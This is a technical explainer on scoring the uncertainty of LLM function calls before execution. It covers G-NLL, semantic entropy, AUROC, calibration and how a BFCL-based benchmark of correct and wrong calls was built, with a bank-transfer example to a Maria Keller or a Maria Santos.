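# Uncertainty quantification for LLM function calling: how it differs from free-text generation

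## Function calls and the question of whether to trust one

Function calling is the most common way for a large language model to act on something outside the conversation. The model writes a short structured string that names a function and gives its arguments, and a program reads the string and runs the function. The function might look up the weather, issue a refund or delete a record. Uncertainty quantification here means giving the string a score that tracks how likely it is to be wrong, before the program acts on it. Researchers developed most of the methods for prose answers, where a mistake is a false sentence that a reader might not believe, whereas a mistaken function call can do damage before anyone reads it.

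### From request to executed call

For example, a customer might type "Send Maria 250 euros for the hotel" to the assistant in a bank's app. The app gives the model this request along with a schema, which describes a function the model may call by listing its name, its parameters, their types, and which parameters are required.

```
{
  "name": "transfer_money",
  "description": "Send money to one of the user's saved contacts.",
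  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "amount":    {"type": "number", "description": "Amount in euros"},
      "recipient": {"type": "string", "description": "Contact's full name"}
    },
    "required": ["amount", "recipient"]
  }
}
```

The app also passes along the customer's saved contacts, and these happen to include both a Maria Keller and a Maria Santos. The model writes:

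```
{"name": "transfer_money",
 "arguments": {"amount": 250, "recipient": "Maria Keller"}}
```

A parameter together with its value is an argument, so this call has two. No money has moved yet. OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, divides the exchange into five steps: (1) the application sends the request and the schemas, (2) the model returns a call, (3) the application runs its own code with the values in the call, (4) the application sends the result back, and (5) the model writes a closing message, perhaps "I've sent Maria Keller 250 euros." Only the application has access to the account, which it uses at step three, so a check on the call has to happen between steps two and three.

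A program can do part of that check by confirming that the string parses, that the function exists and that the amount is a number. OpenAI's "strict mode" makes calls conform reliably to the schema. But a transfer of 2,500 euros to Maria Keller also conforms, as does one of 250 euros to Maria Santos. The schema constrains the form of the call but doesn't determine which Maria the customer meant. The model can also err by calling a function when none of the available functions fits the request.

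*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger et al., 2026), the first evaluation of uncertainty methods on function calls, gives transferring money and deleting data as examples of irreversible actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some evidence on how often such calls run without a person looking first. The company had its model Claude classify 998,481 function calls by customers of its public API. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, which is a much weaker condition than a person reading each call before it runs, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds because, in manual checks, Claude sometimes saw a human where there was none and hardly ever missed one, though customers might still review calls where Anthropic can't see it.

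So perhaps a quarter of calls or more had no visible human involvement. The irreversible share is small but amounts to roughly 8,000 calls in that one sample. Human involvement was also less common on harder work, falling from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones. The calls came from one company's customers in late 2025 and early 2026, and nearly half were for software engineering, where people can test the result and often reverse it, whereas mistakes at a bank would be harder to undo.

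### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

A language model writes in tokens, which are pieces of words, often three or four characters long, though common words usually get their own token. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which can now exceed a hundred thousand tokens by a wide margin, given the request, the schemas and everything it has written so far. The software picks one token and appends it, and the model then computes new probabilities for the next position. The token probability is the probability the model gave to the token the software picked.

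The probability of the whole output is the product of its token probabilities. In an invented example, a model gives 0.98 to the token "250" and 0.6 to "Keller", with the other 0.4 at that position going to "Santos", and every other token in the call has a probability of practically 1. The whole call then has a probability of 0.98 × 0.6, or about 0.59, and nearly all the doubt comes from the choice between "Keller" and "Santos". In practice, people add the logarithms of the probabilities instead, because the product of many numbers below 1 soon becomes too small to handle easily.

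The 0.59 is the probability that the model writes this string, which is different from the probability that the string does what the customer wanted. The two are usually correlated, and every method that uses token probabilities relies on that correlation, but a model that learned a falsehood in training can repeat it with a probability close to 1.

The two common ways to pick tokens are greedy decoding and sampling. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every position, so here it would produce Maria Keller every time. Its output is usually the most probable string overall or close to it, but this isn't guaranteed. Sampling draws each token at random according to the probabilities, so ten sampled calls would name Keller about six times and Santos about four.

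The temperature, *T*, controls how random the sampling is. The sampler raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, Keller's probability rises from 0.6 to 0.69, and at 2 it falls to 0.55. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Ye and colleagues judge the greedy call for correctness and draw ten further calls at temperature 1 to see how much they disagree.

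Ye and colleagues note that the companies behind the most capable models tend not to disclose token probabilities through their APIs. Developers using these models can estimate uncertainty only by drawing samples and comparing them.

### Abstaining, ranking and calibration

An uncertainty score is a number attached to one output, higher when the output is more likely to be wrong. The simplest way to use one is to set a threshold. The application executes calls that score below the threshold and abstains from those that score above it. Abstaining might mean asking the customer "Which Maria?", passing the call to an employee, or refusing. Ye and colleagues trace the idea to a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow on machines that recognise printed characters.

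When an application abstains, some of the calls it holds back would have been correct. An uncertainty score should therefore be higher for wrong calls than for correct ones, so that a threshold can block many wrong calls and few correct ones. The usual measure of this is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong call gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one.

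Suppose an application has produced five calls. Three were correct, with scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and two were wrong, with scores of 0.5 and 0.9. The wrong call has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong call and a correct one, all except the pair with scores of 0.5 and 0.6. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. A score that ranks every wrong call above every correct one gets 1.0, and random guessing gets 0.5. Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling or squaring every score would not change the AUROC.

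Calibration is a different property, and it applies only to scores that can be read as a probability of being correct, usually called "confidence". *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) gives the standard illustration: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. To measure how far a system falls short, researchers sort its predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. The result is the expected calibration error, for which zero is a perfect score.

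A well-calibrated confidence score can still be useless for deciding which function calls to run. Ye and colleagues give the example of a model that gets half its calls right and a method that assigns every call a confidence of 0.5. The calibration is perfect because half the calls are correct, but any threshold either accepts all of them or rejects them all. The AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

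Confidence scores can also rank calls perfectly while being poor estimates of probability. Suppose every correct call from the same model had a confidence of 0.02 and every wrong one 0.01. These scores would be far too low overall, because half the calls are right, but a threshold between the two values would stop every wrong call and no correct ones.

The second failure is also much easier to repair. With some labelled examples, one can fit a curve that maps raw scores to sensible probabilities. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve, is a common choice. As long as the curve always rises, the order of the calls stays the same and so does the AUROC. No curve can help the method that assigns 0.5 every time, because equal scores remain equal. This is why Ye and colleagues treat ranking as the crucial property for abstention and calibration as secondary. Calibration becomes important once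 somebody wants to weigh the chance of an error against its cost. A 5% chance of paying the wrong Maria matters much more at 25,000 euros than at 25, and a ranking alone does not provide that probability.

### Where the methods come from

Nearly all the available methods were developed for question answering. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) surveyed a core of 120 papers in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* and found almost no work before 2024 on systems that plan and call tools. Research until then dealt with single questions with short written answers.

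The obvious way to score a written answer is to add up the logarithms of its token probabilities and treat an improbable answer as doubtful. One difficulty with this in prose is length. Each extra token multiplies the answer's probability by a number below 1, so a long answer looks less certain than a short one even when both are right. Many researchers compensate by dividing by the number of tokens, which assumes that long answers are on average no more doubtful than short ones, an assumption that is sometimes roughly true.

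The other difficulty is paraphrase. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) points out that a model may split its probability between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" without being unsure of the answer. In the paper's example, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy of these answers, a standard measure of how widely probability is spread, is 0.94. If "Rome" is replaced with "It's Paris", the entropy over strings is still 0.94, although the model is now far more certain of the answer. Merging the two ways of saying Paris into a single answer with probability 0.9 lowers the entropy to 0.33.

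Their remedy, semantic entropy, is to draw several answers to the same question, group the ones that mean the same, and compute the entropy over the groups. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, as judged by a smaller language model trained to recognise implication. On 300 pairs of answers that the researchers labelled by hand, this smaller model was right 92.7% of the time for one set of questions and 95.5% for another. With ten answers per question on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the answering model gave an average of 3.9 distinct answers to the questions it got wrong and 1.9 to those it got right.

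*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) tested the method across 30 combinations of model and task. The method's average AUROC was 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy without the grouping. A version that needs no token probabilities, and instead counts how many of the sampled answers fall into each group, did about as well.

Semantic entropy has two weaknesses. The first is that whether two answers belong in the same group depends on context. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method counted these as different answers and so indicated uncertainty that probably wasn't there. The second, more serious weakness is that the method misses errors the model repeats. It detects wrong answers that are arbitrary, meaning that they change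 from one sample to the next. If a model has learned a misconception and gives the same wrong answer in all ten samples, the entropy is zero. It would also be zero if the bank's assistant wrote "Maria Keller" in all ten samples when the customer meant Maria Santos.

By 2024, the favoured approach was to sample many answers and compare their meanings. Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, questioned whether the extra answers were necessary. They start from scoring rules, which are formulas for grading a probabilistic prediction against the outcome. If the grade is the logarithm of the probability the prediction gave to the outcome, the resulting measure of uncertainty is an entropy over every possible output, which has to be estimated by sampling because there are too many outputs to enumerate. If the grade is all-or-nothing, depending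 only on whether the outcome was the most probable one, the measure is one minus the probability of the most probable output, which requires only that one string.

Finding the most probable string itself takes a lot of computation, so they use the greedy output instead and sum the negative logarithms of its token probabilities. They call this score G-NLL, for greedy negative log-likelihood. In their free-text experiments it matched or beat the sampling methods with a fraction of the computation. They also complain that much earlier work either divided this kind of score by length or left it out of the comparison, and they list both papers on semantic entropy among those that left it out. The complaint seems fair, because the 0.691 in the experiments by Farquhar and colleagues comes from another method that samples several answers and normalises for length. The gap between 0.691 and 0.790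 therefore shows the value of grouping by meaning, but not whether sampling beats a plain sum over one answer.

That was roughly the state of the argument when Ye and colleagues, from Oxford and Apple, applied both kinds of score to function calls. The group includes Aichberger and Yarin Gal, one of the originators of semantic entropy.

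## How function calls differ from free-text answers

Semantic entropy and G-NLL were developed for free-text answers. A function call is also a sequence of tokens with probabilities, so a developer can apply either score to it unchanged. But a call allows much less variation in wording than a sentence, and a program reads it, which changes what counts as a right answer and what happens after a wrong one. Researchers have measured some of these differences, while others are supported only by argument or a few examples.

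### Names and values copied from the prompt

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, or BFCL, is a public set of requests, schemas and reference calls, and Ye and colleagues built their tests on it. One of its easiest requests asks for the area of a triangle with a base of 10 and a height of 5. The schema lists a single function with the parameters `base`, `height` and an optional `unit`, so the right call is:

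```
calculate_triangle_area(base=10, height=5)
```

Apart from the punctuation, everything in this call is already in the prompt. The names come from the schema and the numbers from the request. Only one available function begins with "calculate", so once the model has written that word, the rest of the name is almost determined.

Ye and colleagues take a question from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries: when was *The Wolf of Wall Street* filmed? A correct free-text answer could open with "Filming", "The", "It" or "August". The reference answer is several sentences long and mentions three dates. A low token probability in such an answer may mean that the model is unsure of the date, or only that it could have phrased the sentence another way. The phrasing of a function call is mostly fixed, so a low probability there is better evidence that the model is unsure what to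 do.

A function's schema makes output that doesn't fit it unlikely but doesn't rule it out. Ye and colleagues analyse a call by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, that looks up the value of Rodin's sculpture *The Kiss*. The schema defines two parameters, `sculpture` and `artist`, but the model added a third, `year=1882`.

### How concentrated the doubt is

Ye and colleagues compared token probabilities for function calls and free-text answers across eight open models of up to 12 billion parameters. The average token probability was 0.97 on 1,000 BFCL requests and 0.71 on Natural Questions. Sampled outputs also varied less for BFCL, falling into an average of 3.4 distinct groups, compared with 6.4 for Natural Questions. The paper doesn't specify the grouping rule, which affects these counts. A strict rule would count two calls as different if one used single quotes and the other double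 quotes.

In the *Kiss* example, nearly every token had a probability of about 1. Fewer than five had a noticeably lower probability, including the one that starts the mistaken `year`. At those tokens, the model's second choice was either another way of writing the same thing or much less likely than the first. Ye and colleagues report that both patterns hold in general, but the two averages are their only figures for this across models.

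An average token probability of 0.97 doesn't show whether the uncertainty is concentrated in a few tokens or spread across many. A 60-token call has that average if three tokens have a probability of 0.4 and the other 57 have a probability of 1, but also if all 60 have a probability of 0.97. So the researchers measured the lower overall uncertainty in function calls, but their evidence that it is concentrated in a few tokens comes mainly from examples they inspected.

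*EARL* (2025) supports this idea with evidence from another formal language, Verilog, which is used to describe computer chips. It examined more than 210,000 tokens from a model that writes Verilog and found that the tokens with the lowest entropy were almost all dictated by the grammar, such as module headers and white space. The tokens with the highest entropy controlled what the circuit does and when. The same word could have low or high entropy, depending on whether the context had already determined it.

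Uncertainty in prose is also somewhat concentrated in a minority of tokens. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) sampled a million tokens from Qwen3-8B as it reasoned through competition mathematics problems. Four-fifths had an entropy below 0.672, slightly less than that of an even choice between two tokens (0.69). The remaining fifth would amount to about a hundred tokens in a 500-token solution. The two papers measure uncertainty differently, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but the difference between calls and prose seems to be one of degree.

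Ye and colleagues attribute the high probabilities to the restricted format and to having the functions in the prompt, and they expect the same pattern in function calling beyond BFCL. However, their comparison changes the type of question as well as the answer format. Natural Questions asks for facts that the model has to remember, whereas BFCL's requests often contain the values that the call needs. Some of the gap between 0.71 and 0.97 may therefore come from harder questions rather than freer wording. A cleaner test would ask a model the same question twice, once for a written answer and once for a function call.

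BFCL's values may also be unusually easy. Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, found that BFCL is much less diverse than a set they generated. They conjecture that a model can turn a famous company's name into its stock ticker but fails on obscure companies. If so, the average on BFCL is probably higher than it would be on requests from a stockbroker's customers.

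If the model's uncertainty is concentrated in a few tokens, the token probabilities from a single greedily decoded call already capture most of it, and ten sampled calls may be identical and add no information.

### When the right answer is no call

A model that answers questions always produces text to score, and even "I don't know" has token probabilities. With function calling, the correct output may contain no call to score. BFCL includes 240 such requests, including one for the area of a triangle when the only function computes body mass index. In other cases, the function fits but the request is incomplete. Greenstein and colleagues give the example "Book a flight leaving Paris tomorrow", which has no destination. In a banking app, "Send Maria some money" would similarly lack an amount.

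*PluginEval* (Xu, Julius and colleagues, 2026) describes a function call as three decisions in order: whether the request needs a tool, whether a particular tool fits, and whether the request contains enough information to fill in the required arguments. An error in an early decision makes the later ones useless, because correct arguments don't help if the function shouldn't be called.

Xu and colleagues tested five large models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 3,000 requests in Chinese. Five hundred of the requests were written to tempt the models into a call they shouldn't make, and the models made one 19% to 33% of the time. They left out a required call on 14% to 34% of the other requests. On an easier mix of requests, the rate of unwanted calls fell to between 4% and 13%. Neither kind of error was rare, though the rates depend heavily on the test and newer models have since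 appeared.

This leaves a gap in the evaluation of uncertainty scores. Because a correct refusal contains no call to score, Ye and colleagues kept only those of the 240 requests on which the model wrongly made a call, which left between 37 and 215 requests, depending on the model. Their results show how well a score flags calls that the model shouldn't have made, but not how well it flags mistaken refusals. A mistaken refusal rarely does damage, but a customer whose transfer never happens would still consider it a failure.

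A refusal to call a function also consists of tokens, and the model often makes this decision at the first one, where it begins either a call or a sentence. A model that writes out its reasoning first decides later. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) tested a rule that uses the probability of a tool-call token at the first position to decide whether a model should use a tool or answer directly. The rule reached 85.6% accuracy with an average of 0.76 calls per task. A probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, reached 90.4% with about the same number of calls. The first token is therefore a usable signal for both outcomes, but a weaker one than the activations.

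### Checking a call by program

Deciding whether a written answer is correct usually takes a reader. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gives the example of a question whose recorded answer is "Federal Bureau of Investigation". A model might write "the FBI" or "F.B.I.", and string-matching rules tend to reject some right answers and accept some wrong ones. The researchers used another language model to judge the answers.

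Much of a function call is easier to check than a free-text answer. The function's name either matches the reference or it doesn't, and the same is true of an argument such as an amount of 250. In *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) attribute the earlier lack of a standard benchmark partly to the difficulty of judging when a call is valid. They parse each call into an abstract syntax tree (AST), a structured record of the function's name and arguments, which a program then compares with a reference. The method scales easily to thousands of functions.

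Arguments are harder to check than function names. Xu and colleagues match names exactly, but they consider exact matching inadequate for arguments and have GPT-5.2 compare those by meaning. Three human reviewers checked 300 of its verdicts. They agreed with every verdict that a call was missing or unwanted, but with only 88% to 93% of the verdicts that an argument was wrong.

Mechanical checking helps uncertainty estimation because a program can mark thousands of calls right or wrong in minutes, and researchers need many such labels to compute an AUROC or fit a calibration curve. However, any fault in the references or the matching rule carries over into the labels.

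A reference call exists only in a test set. When a customer types a request into the bank's app, nobody has written down the right answer. Some checks don't need a reference call, and the simplest is confirming that the call fits the schema. *StateMirror* (2026) adds another check for coding agents, which are models that edit and run software. Before a proposed action runs, it lists conditions that should hold in the environment, tests them, and warns about each one that is false. Of the 1,401 faulty actions in its test set, 785 involve imports of other code and 311 involve files or paths, while only 49 break a tool's schema. The researchers assembled the set, so the proportions may not match everyday use, but they suggest that a schema check alone would miss most of the errors coding agents make.

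Such checks also change which calls an uncertainty score needs to assess. An application that already rejects calls with invented parameters or missing files needs the score for the calls that pass, such as a well-formed transfer to the wrong Maria. The published results cover a slightly different set of calls, because Ye and colleagues excluded only those that a program couldn't parse, 3.4% on average. They kept errors like `year=1882`, which a comparison with the schema would have caught.

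### Errors that take effect

Ye and colleagues argue that a wrong function call can do more damage than a wrong sentence. This is plausible, but they don't measure harm. They score calls by comparing them with references, without running the calls.

They leave out calls that don't parse for the same reason. A garbled written answer is a wrong answer, but a garbled call never runs, so it can't move any money. Their argument applies much more to some functions than to others. An application can safely repeat a hotel search if the first one was wrong, but it may not be able to reverse a money transfer.

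### Four ways for two calls to be the same

Both labelling and sampling need a rule for when two calls are the same. A labeller compares the model's call with a reference, and a multi-sample method compares the samples with one another. Researchers use at least four rules, and a hotel search shows how they differ. The example adapts one from Zhong, Du and colleagues (2025), in *ComplexFuncBench*, a set of 1,000 requests that use travel functions from Booking.com. The function takes a city and a number of adults, which defaults to 1 if the call leaves it out. The reference call is:

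```
search_hotels(city="New York", adults=1)
```

The table compares three other calls with it.

| Call | Identical string | Same parsed structure | Same effect when executed | Each implies the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `search_hotels(adults=1, city='New York')` | no | yes | yes | yes |
| `search_hotels(city="New York")` | no | no | yes | only if the judge knows the default |
| `search_hotels(city="NYC", adults=1)` | no | no | depends on the hotel service | yes |

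Comparing strings is the strictest rule and the easiest to apply. It rejects all three calls, even the one that only reorders the arguments and changes the quotation marks.

AST matching ignores such differences, since it compares the function's name and the set of arguments. It still rejects the call without `adults`, because the reference has two arguments and this call has one. It also rejects "NYC", which is a different string from "New York".

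Calls can also be compared by their effect, meaning what the software does with them. Leaving out `adults` changes nothing because the software fills in the 1. Zhong and colleagues use this case to illustrate one of their rules, which treats two calls as equivalent if they return identical results. The effect of "NYC" is less predictable, because one hotel service might resolve both names to the same city while another might search for a city spelled "NYC" and find nothing.

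Semantic entropy treats two texts as equivalent if each entails the other. A judge that recognizes the abbreviation will match "NYC" with "New York", but an omitted default is harder to handle. A search for one adult in New York entails a search in New York, but the reverse holds only if the judge has the schema, which shows that the number of adults defaults to one.

The four rules do not get steadily looser, because the last two, entailment and effect, can disagree in both directions. Judging by effect passes the call with the missing default, which can fail by entailment, and can fail "NYC", which passes by entailment. The important thing about a call is what the software does with the string, so Ye and colleagues regard entailment as the wrong relation for function calls. When they tried it on one model, it worked much worse than comparing strings.

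Benchmarks handle the same cases differently. *HammerBench* (2024), which tests assistants on mobile phones, has a language model compare calls by meaning. The model is told to accept "Offices" for "office" but to reject any two calls with different numbers of parameters, so the missing default would fail. Zhong and colleagues would accept the missing default. They would probably accept "NYC" too, because they let GPT-4o decide whether two values mean the same and give "NY" as an example. Xu and colleagues allow aliases but are strict about time, so a range of dates never matches a single date.

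Even a single benchmark can judge the same call in several ways. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) reports three figures for API-Bank, an older benchmark: how many outputs parse, how many match the reference call's function name and all its arguments, and how many pass functional checks written for that function. A call can be correct by one measure and wrong by another. Since an AUROC depends on which calls count as wrong, results from papers with different rules aren't strictly comparable.

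The choice of matching rule also affects the uncertainty score when the method draws samples. Suppose that six of ten sampled calls to a hotel service have "New York" and four have "NYC". Under AST matching the entropy is 0.67, the same as if six transfers went to Maria Keller and four to Maria Santos. The first split is harmless if the hotel service accepts both names. A rule that is too loose merges calls that do different things, which makes the uncertainty score too low.

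Comparing calls by their effects would avoid both problems, but the application would have to run all ten calls before deciding whether to run one. This is acceptable for a hotel search, but not for a bank transfer unless the bank has a test copy of its system where the calls can run without moving money.

### Free text inside a call

Function calls differ least from free-text answers when an argument is itself free text. Suppose the bank's assistant can also send email, and the customer asks it to let Maria know about the payment. The body of that email is a free-text argument.

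```
send_email(
  to="maria.keller@example.com",
  body="Hi Maria, I've just sent you the 250 euros for the hotel."
)
```

Only one address is correct, but thousands of messages would be acceptable. Ten samples will probably contain ten different messages, so AST matching will put each call in its own group. If the samples count equally, the entropy is 2.30, the maximum for ten samples, whether all ten calls tell the right person the same thing in different words or half of them go to Maria Santos instead.

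Summing the tokens' negative log-probabilities, as G-NLL does, doesn't solve the problem. A longer message of 60 tokens, with the same average probability of 0.71 that Ye and colleagues found for Natural Questions, would add at least 20 to the score, while a probability of 0.6 for the recipient would add about 0.5. The score would mostly reflect how long and how freely worded the message is, and very little of the doubt about the recipient. Dropping the tokens that the format dictates wouldn't help much, because Ye and colleagues' rule for doing so keeps the tokens of an argument's value.

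The email is also hard to check mechanically because there is no single reference message for a program to match. A person or a language model has to judge it, as with any other written answer.

Search queries fall somewhere in between. "Hotels near Termini station Rome" and "Rome hotels close to Termini" are different strings that probably return much the same list. Running both is harmless, so their results can be compared, but requiring identical results would be too strict because the queries would count as different if two hotels swapped places. The comparison therefore needs a threshold for how much the lists must overlap, and any threshold is a little arbitrary.

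One could compare arguments according to their type, checking addresses and amounts for exact matches and messages for equivalent meaning. Entailment would suit the messages because it was designed for prose. How much this would help is an open question. Ye and colleagues report results by the number of available functions and the number of calls a request needs, but not by argument type, and the BFCL examples they print have short values such as side lengths, artists' names and a number of minutes. The average of 0.97 is good evidence about calls like those. For a call that consists mostly of an email, a result closer to the figure for written answers seems more likely.

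Even in an email, a few details matter. If the amount is 250 euros in one sample and 2,500 in another, a useful uncertainty score has to distinguish that difference from variation in the rest of the wording.

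## Building a benchmark of correct and incorrect calls

An AUROC compares the scores of wrong calls with those of correct ones, so computing one requires a large set of calls labeled correct or wrong. Building this set takes requests with known answers, models to respond to them, and a rule for comparing the responses with the answers. Ye and colleagues built the first such set for function calling from BFCL's public requests. Their results depend on several choices they made in building it and on how many of the labels are right.

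### The requests

The benchmark uses five of BFCL's tasks, with 1,240 requests in total. Four of the tasks differ in how many functions the model can choose from and how many calls the request needs. In the fifth, Irrelevance, the only available function doesn't fit the request, so the model should not call any function.

| Task | Requests | Functions offered | Calls needed | Average accuracy | Wrong responses per model |
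|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 400 | one | one | just under 92% | about 33 |
| Multiple | 200 | several | one | 90% | about 20 |
| Parallel | 200 | only what is needed | several | 84% | about 32 |
| Parallel-Multiple | 200 | several, some unnecessary | several | 79% | about 42 |
| Irrelevance | 240 | one, unsuitable | none | varies widely | 37 to 215 |

The accuracies are averages over eight models, and for the first four tasks the last column is the number of requests multiplied by the error rate.

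In one Parallel request, the user wants Spotify to play Taylor Swift for 20 minutes and Maroon 5 for 15, which takes two calls to the same function. One Multiple request comes with a function that describes triangles and another that describes circles. The request about Rodin's *The Kiss* belongs to Parallel-Multiple, because it also asks about historical events and so needs a second function.

Each response gets a single label, even if it contains several calls. The response about *The Kiss* is labeled wrong because its last call has one extra argument, although its other calls were correct. An application could run the correct calls and hold back only the faulty one, but the benchmark doesn't test whether a score can distinguish between them.

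BFCL provides reference answers, but its requests are fairly simple. The model sees all the candidate functions in its prompt and responds once, whereas an agent may take dozens of steps, and a mistake in an early step can spoil the later ones. Ye and colleagues leave such multi-step tasks to future work. Greenstein and colleagues describe the same 1,240 requests as static examples that experts wrote and selected. Because the set is public and never changes, it may also be in the models' training data, which would make the models more accurate and more confident on it than on a customer's new request.

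### The models and their responses

The eight models are small, with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters, and anyone can download them. Four are from Alibaba's Qwen family, three are Google's Gemma models and one is from Mistral. Ye and colleagues needed token probabilities, which ruled out most of the leading commercial models, and the largest open models wouldn't run on their hardware. They argue that small models are interesting in their own right because function calling on a phone has to rely on them.

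A benchmark of mistakes also benefits from models that make mistakes, and BFCL's simpler tasks are becoming too easy to test uncertainty scores on the best models. *Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends each request to the cheapest model likely to get it right. The eight models tested, including GPT-5.4, got 86% to 96% of 100 single-turn BFCL requests right. At 96% accuracy, the four answerable tasks would give only about 40 wrong responses out of 1,000.

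Ye and colleagues label the greedy output for each request using BFCL's own AST matching. BFCL's references can list several acceptable values for a parameter, so the check is somewhat more forgiving than a comparison with a single call. With greedy decoding, the label hardly depends on chance. Agarwal and colleagues used the models' default temperatures. When they ran an earlier set of models 20 times, each model's outcome stayed the same on 78% to 90% of requests, and on the rest the same model was sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

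The drawback is that many applications don't decode greedily. If the bank's assistant samples its calls, the call that runs may differ from the greedy call the benchmark would have labeled. A benchmark could label a sampled call instead, but then G-NLL, which is defined on the greedy output, would score a different string from the one labeled.

Ye and colleagues took the ten samples and the temperature of 1 from Farquhar and colleagues' work on prose. On four data-centre GPUs, generating the greedy outputs for all requests and models took about 40 minutes, and generating the samples took about three hours. They also tried 5 to 40 samples and temperatures from 0.5 to 3, and both settings made some difference to how well the sampling methods did.

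### The responses they leave out

The calculation includes only parseable responses to the 1,000 answerable requests and unwanted calls in response to the 240 Irrelevance requests. The table shows how many there are for each model.

| Model | Parseable responses, of 1,000 | Unwanted calls, of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 983 | 215 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 980 | 85 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 999 | 59 |
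| Qwen3, 4 billion | 997 | 37 |
| Ministral, 8 billion | 987 | 102 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 987 | 61 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 832 | 121 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 962 | 78 |

On average, 3.4% of responses were unparseable, but the rate varied widely between models. The smaller Gemma 3 produced 168 of the 273 unparseable responses, and without it the average would be 1.5%. To see whether excluding these responses mattered, Ye and colleagues repeated the analysis with them counted as wrong. The new ranking of the scoring methods had a correlation of 0.94 with the original, where 1 would mean an identical order, and G-NLL's position relative to the entropy methods did not change.

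I would have expected a bigger effect for the one model that loses a sixth of its responses, but the overall ranking seems safe.

 

The benchmark still leaves out second attempts. When a call fails to run, an application would probably ask the model to try again, and the new call might run but be wrong.

The Irrelevance task can't be used on its own. A model that refused every request would get full marks on it, and the calls that Ye and colleagues keep from it are all wrong, so there are no correct calls to compare them with when computing an AUROC. They therefore combine its unwanted calls with the Simple task in one dataset and with all four answerable tasks in another.

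This makes the mixture different for every model. The smallest Qwen model adds 215 unwanted calls and Qwen3 adds 37. On average, the mixture has about 95 unwanted calls and about 33 wrong responses from Simple, so the combined result mostly measures how well a score detects calls that shouldn't have been made, and to a lesser degree how well it detects bad arguments. The rate of unwanted calls also depends heavily on training. Greenstein and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B, another small open model, got 1.3% of the Irrelevance requests right. After they fine-tuned it on three different sets of function-calling examples, it got between 93% and 98% right.

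### Why the tasks have to be pooled

The AUROC of two pooled tasks can differ from the average of their separate AUROCs, because pooling creates new pairs in which the wrong call comes from one task and the correct call from the other. Accuracy does average, so a model that gets 95% of one task right and 85% of another of the same size gets 90% of the two together.

Suppose a score gives 1 to a correct balance lookup and 2 to a wrong one, and gives 3 to a correct transfer and 4 to a wrong one. Within each task, the wrong call has the higher score, so both AUROCs are 1.0. Pooled, there are four pairs of a wrong call and a correct one:

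| Wrong call | Correct call | Higher score for the wrong call? |
|---|---|---|
| lookup, 2 | lookup, 1 | yes |
| lookup, 2 | transfer, 3 | no |
| transfer, 4 | lookup, 1 | yes |
| transfer, 4 | transfer, 3 | yes |

The pooled AUROC is 0.75. The difference affects an application that uses a single threshold. With a threshold of 2.5, the application runs the wrong lookup and blocks the correct transfer. Lowering the threshold to 1.5 still blocks the correct transfer, and raising it to 3.5 still runs the wrong lookup.

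Given the accuracies in the first table, about three-quarters of the pairs in the pool of all four answerable tasks combine calls from different tasks. Pooling can also raise an AUROC if the scores are generally higher on the harder task, because this helps separate the many errors there from the many correct calls on the other tasks.

Ye and colleagues form four pools. One mixes requests that offer a single function with requests that offer several, two mix requests that need one call with requests that need several, and the largest contains all 1,000 answerable requests. They argue that setting a different threshold for every kind of request would generally be impractical. This seems right for a general assistant, but a bank knows which function a call names before running it, so it could use one threshold for transfers and another for lookups. It would need enough labelled mistakes for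 each function to set the thresholds, and it won't have them for rarely used functions. Pooling left G-NLL's AUROC about the same and lowered that of some other methods.

### How precise the results are

The precision of an AUROC depends much more on the number of wrong responses than on the number of requests. Multiple has 200 requests but only about 20 wrong responses per model, so chance variation in the scores of a few wrong responses can shift the result noticeably.

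Ye and colleagues estimate this effect with the bootstrap. They draw a new set of responses at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, recompute the AUROC, and do this 1,000 times. The spread of the results is the standard error. For G-NLL it averages 0.065 on Multiple, 0.045 on Simple and 0.025 on the pool of all four tasks. Many of the differences between scoring methods are smaller than these errors.

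The researchers point out that these figures describe the AUROC of a single model, not the average over eight models. The figures also don't account for problems that resampling the same responses can't reveal, such as wrong labels or kinds of requests missing from BFCL.

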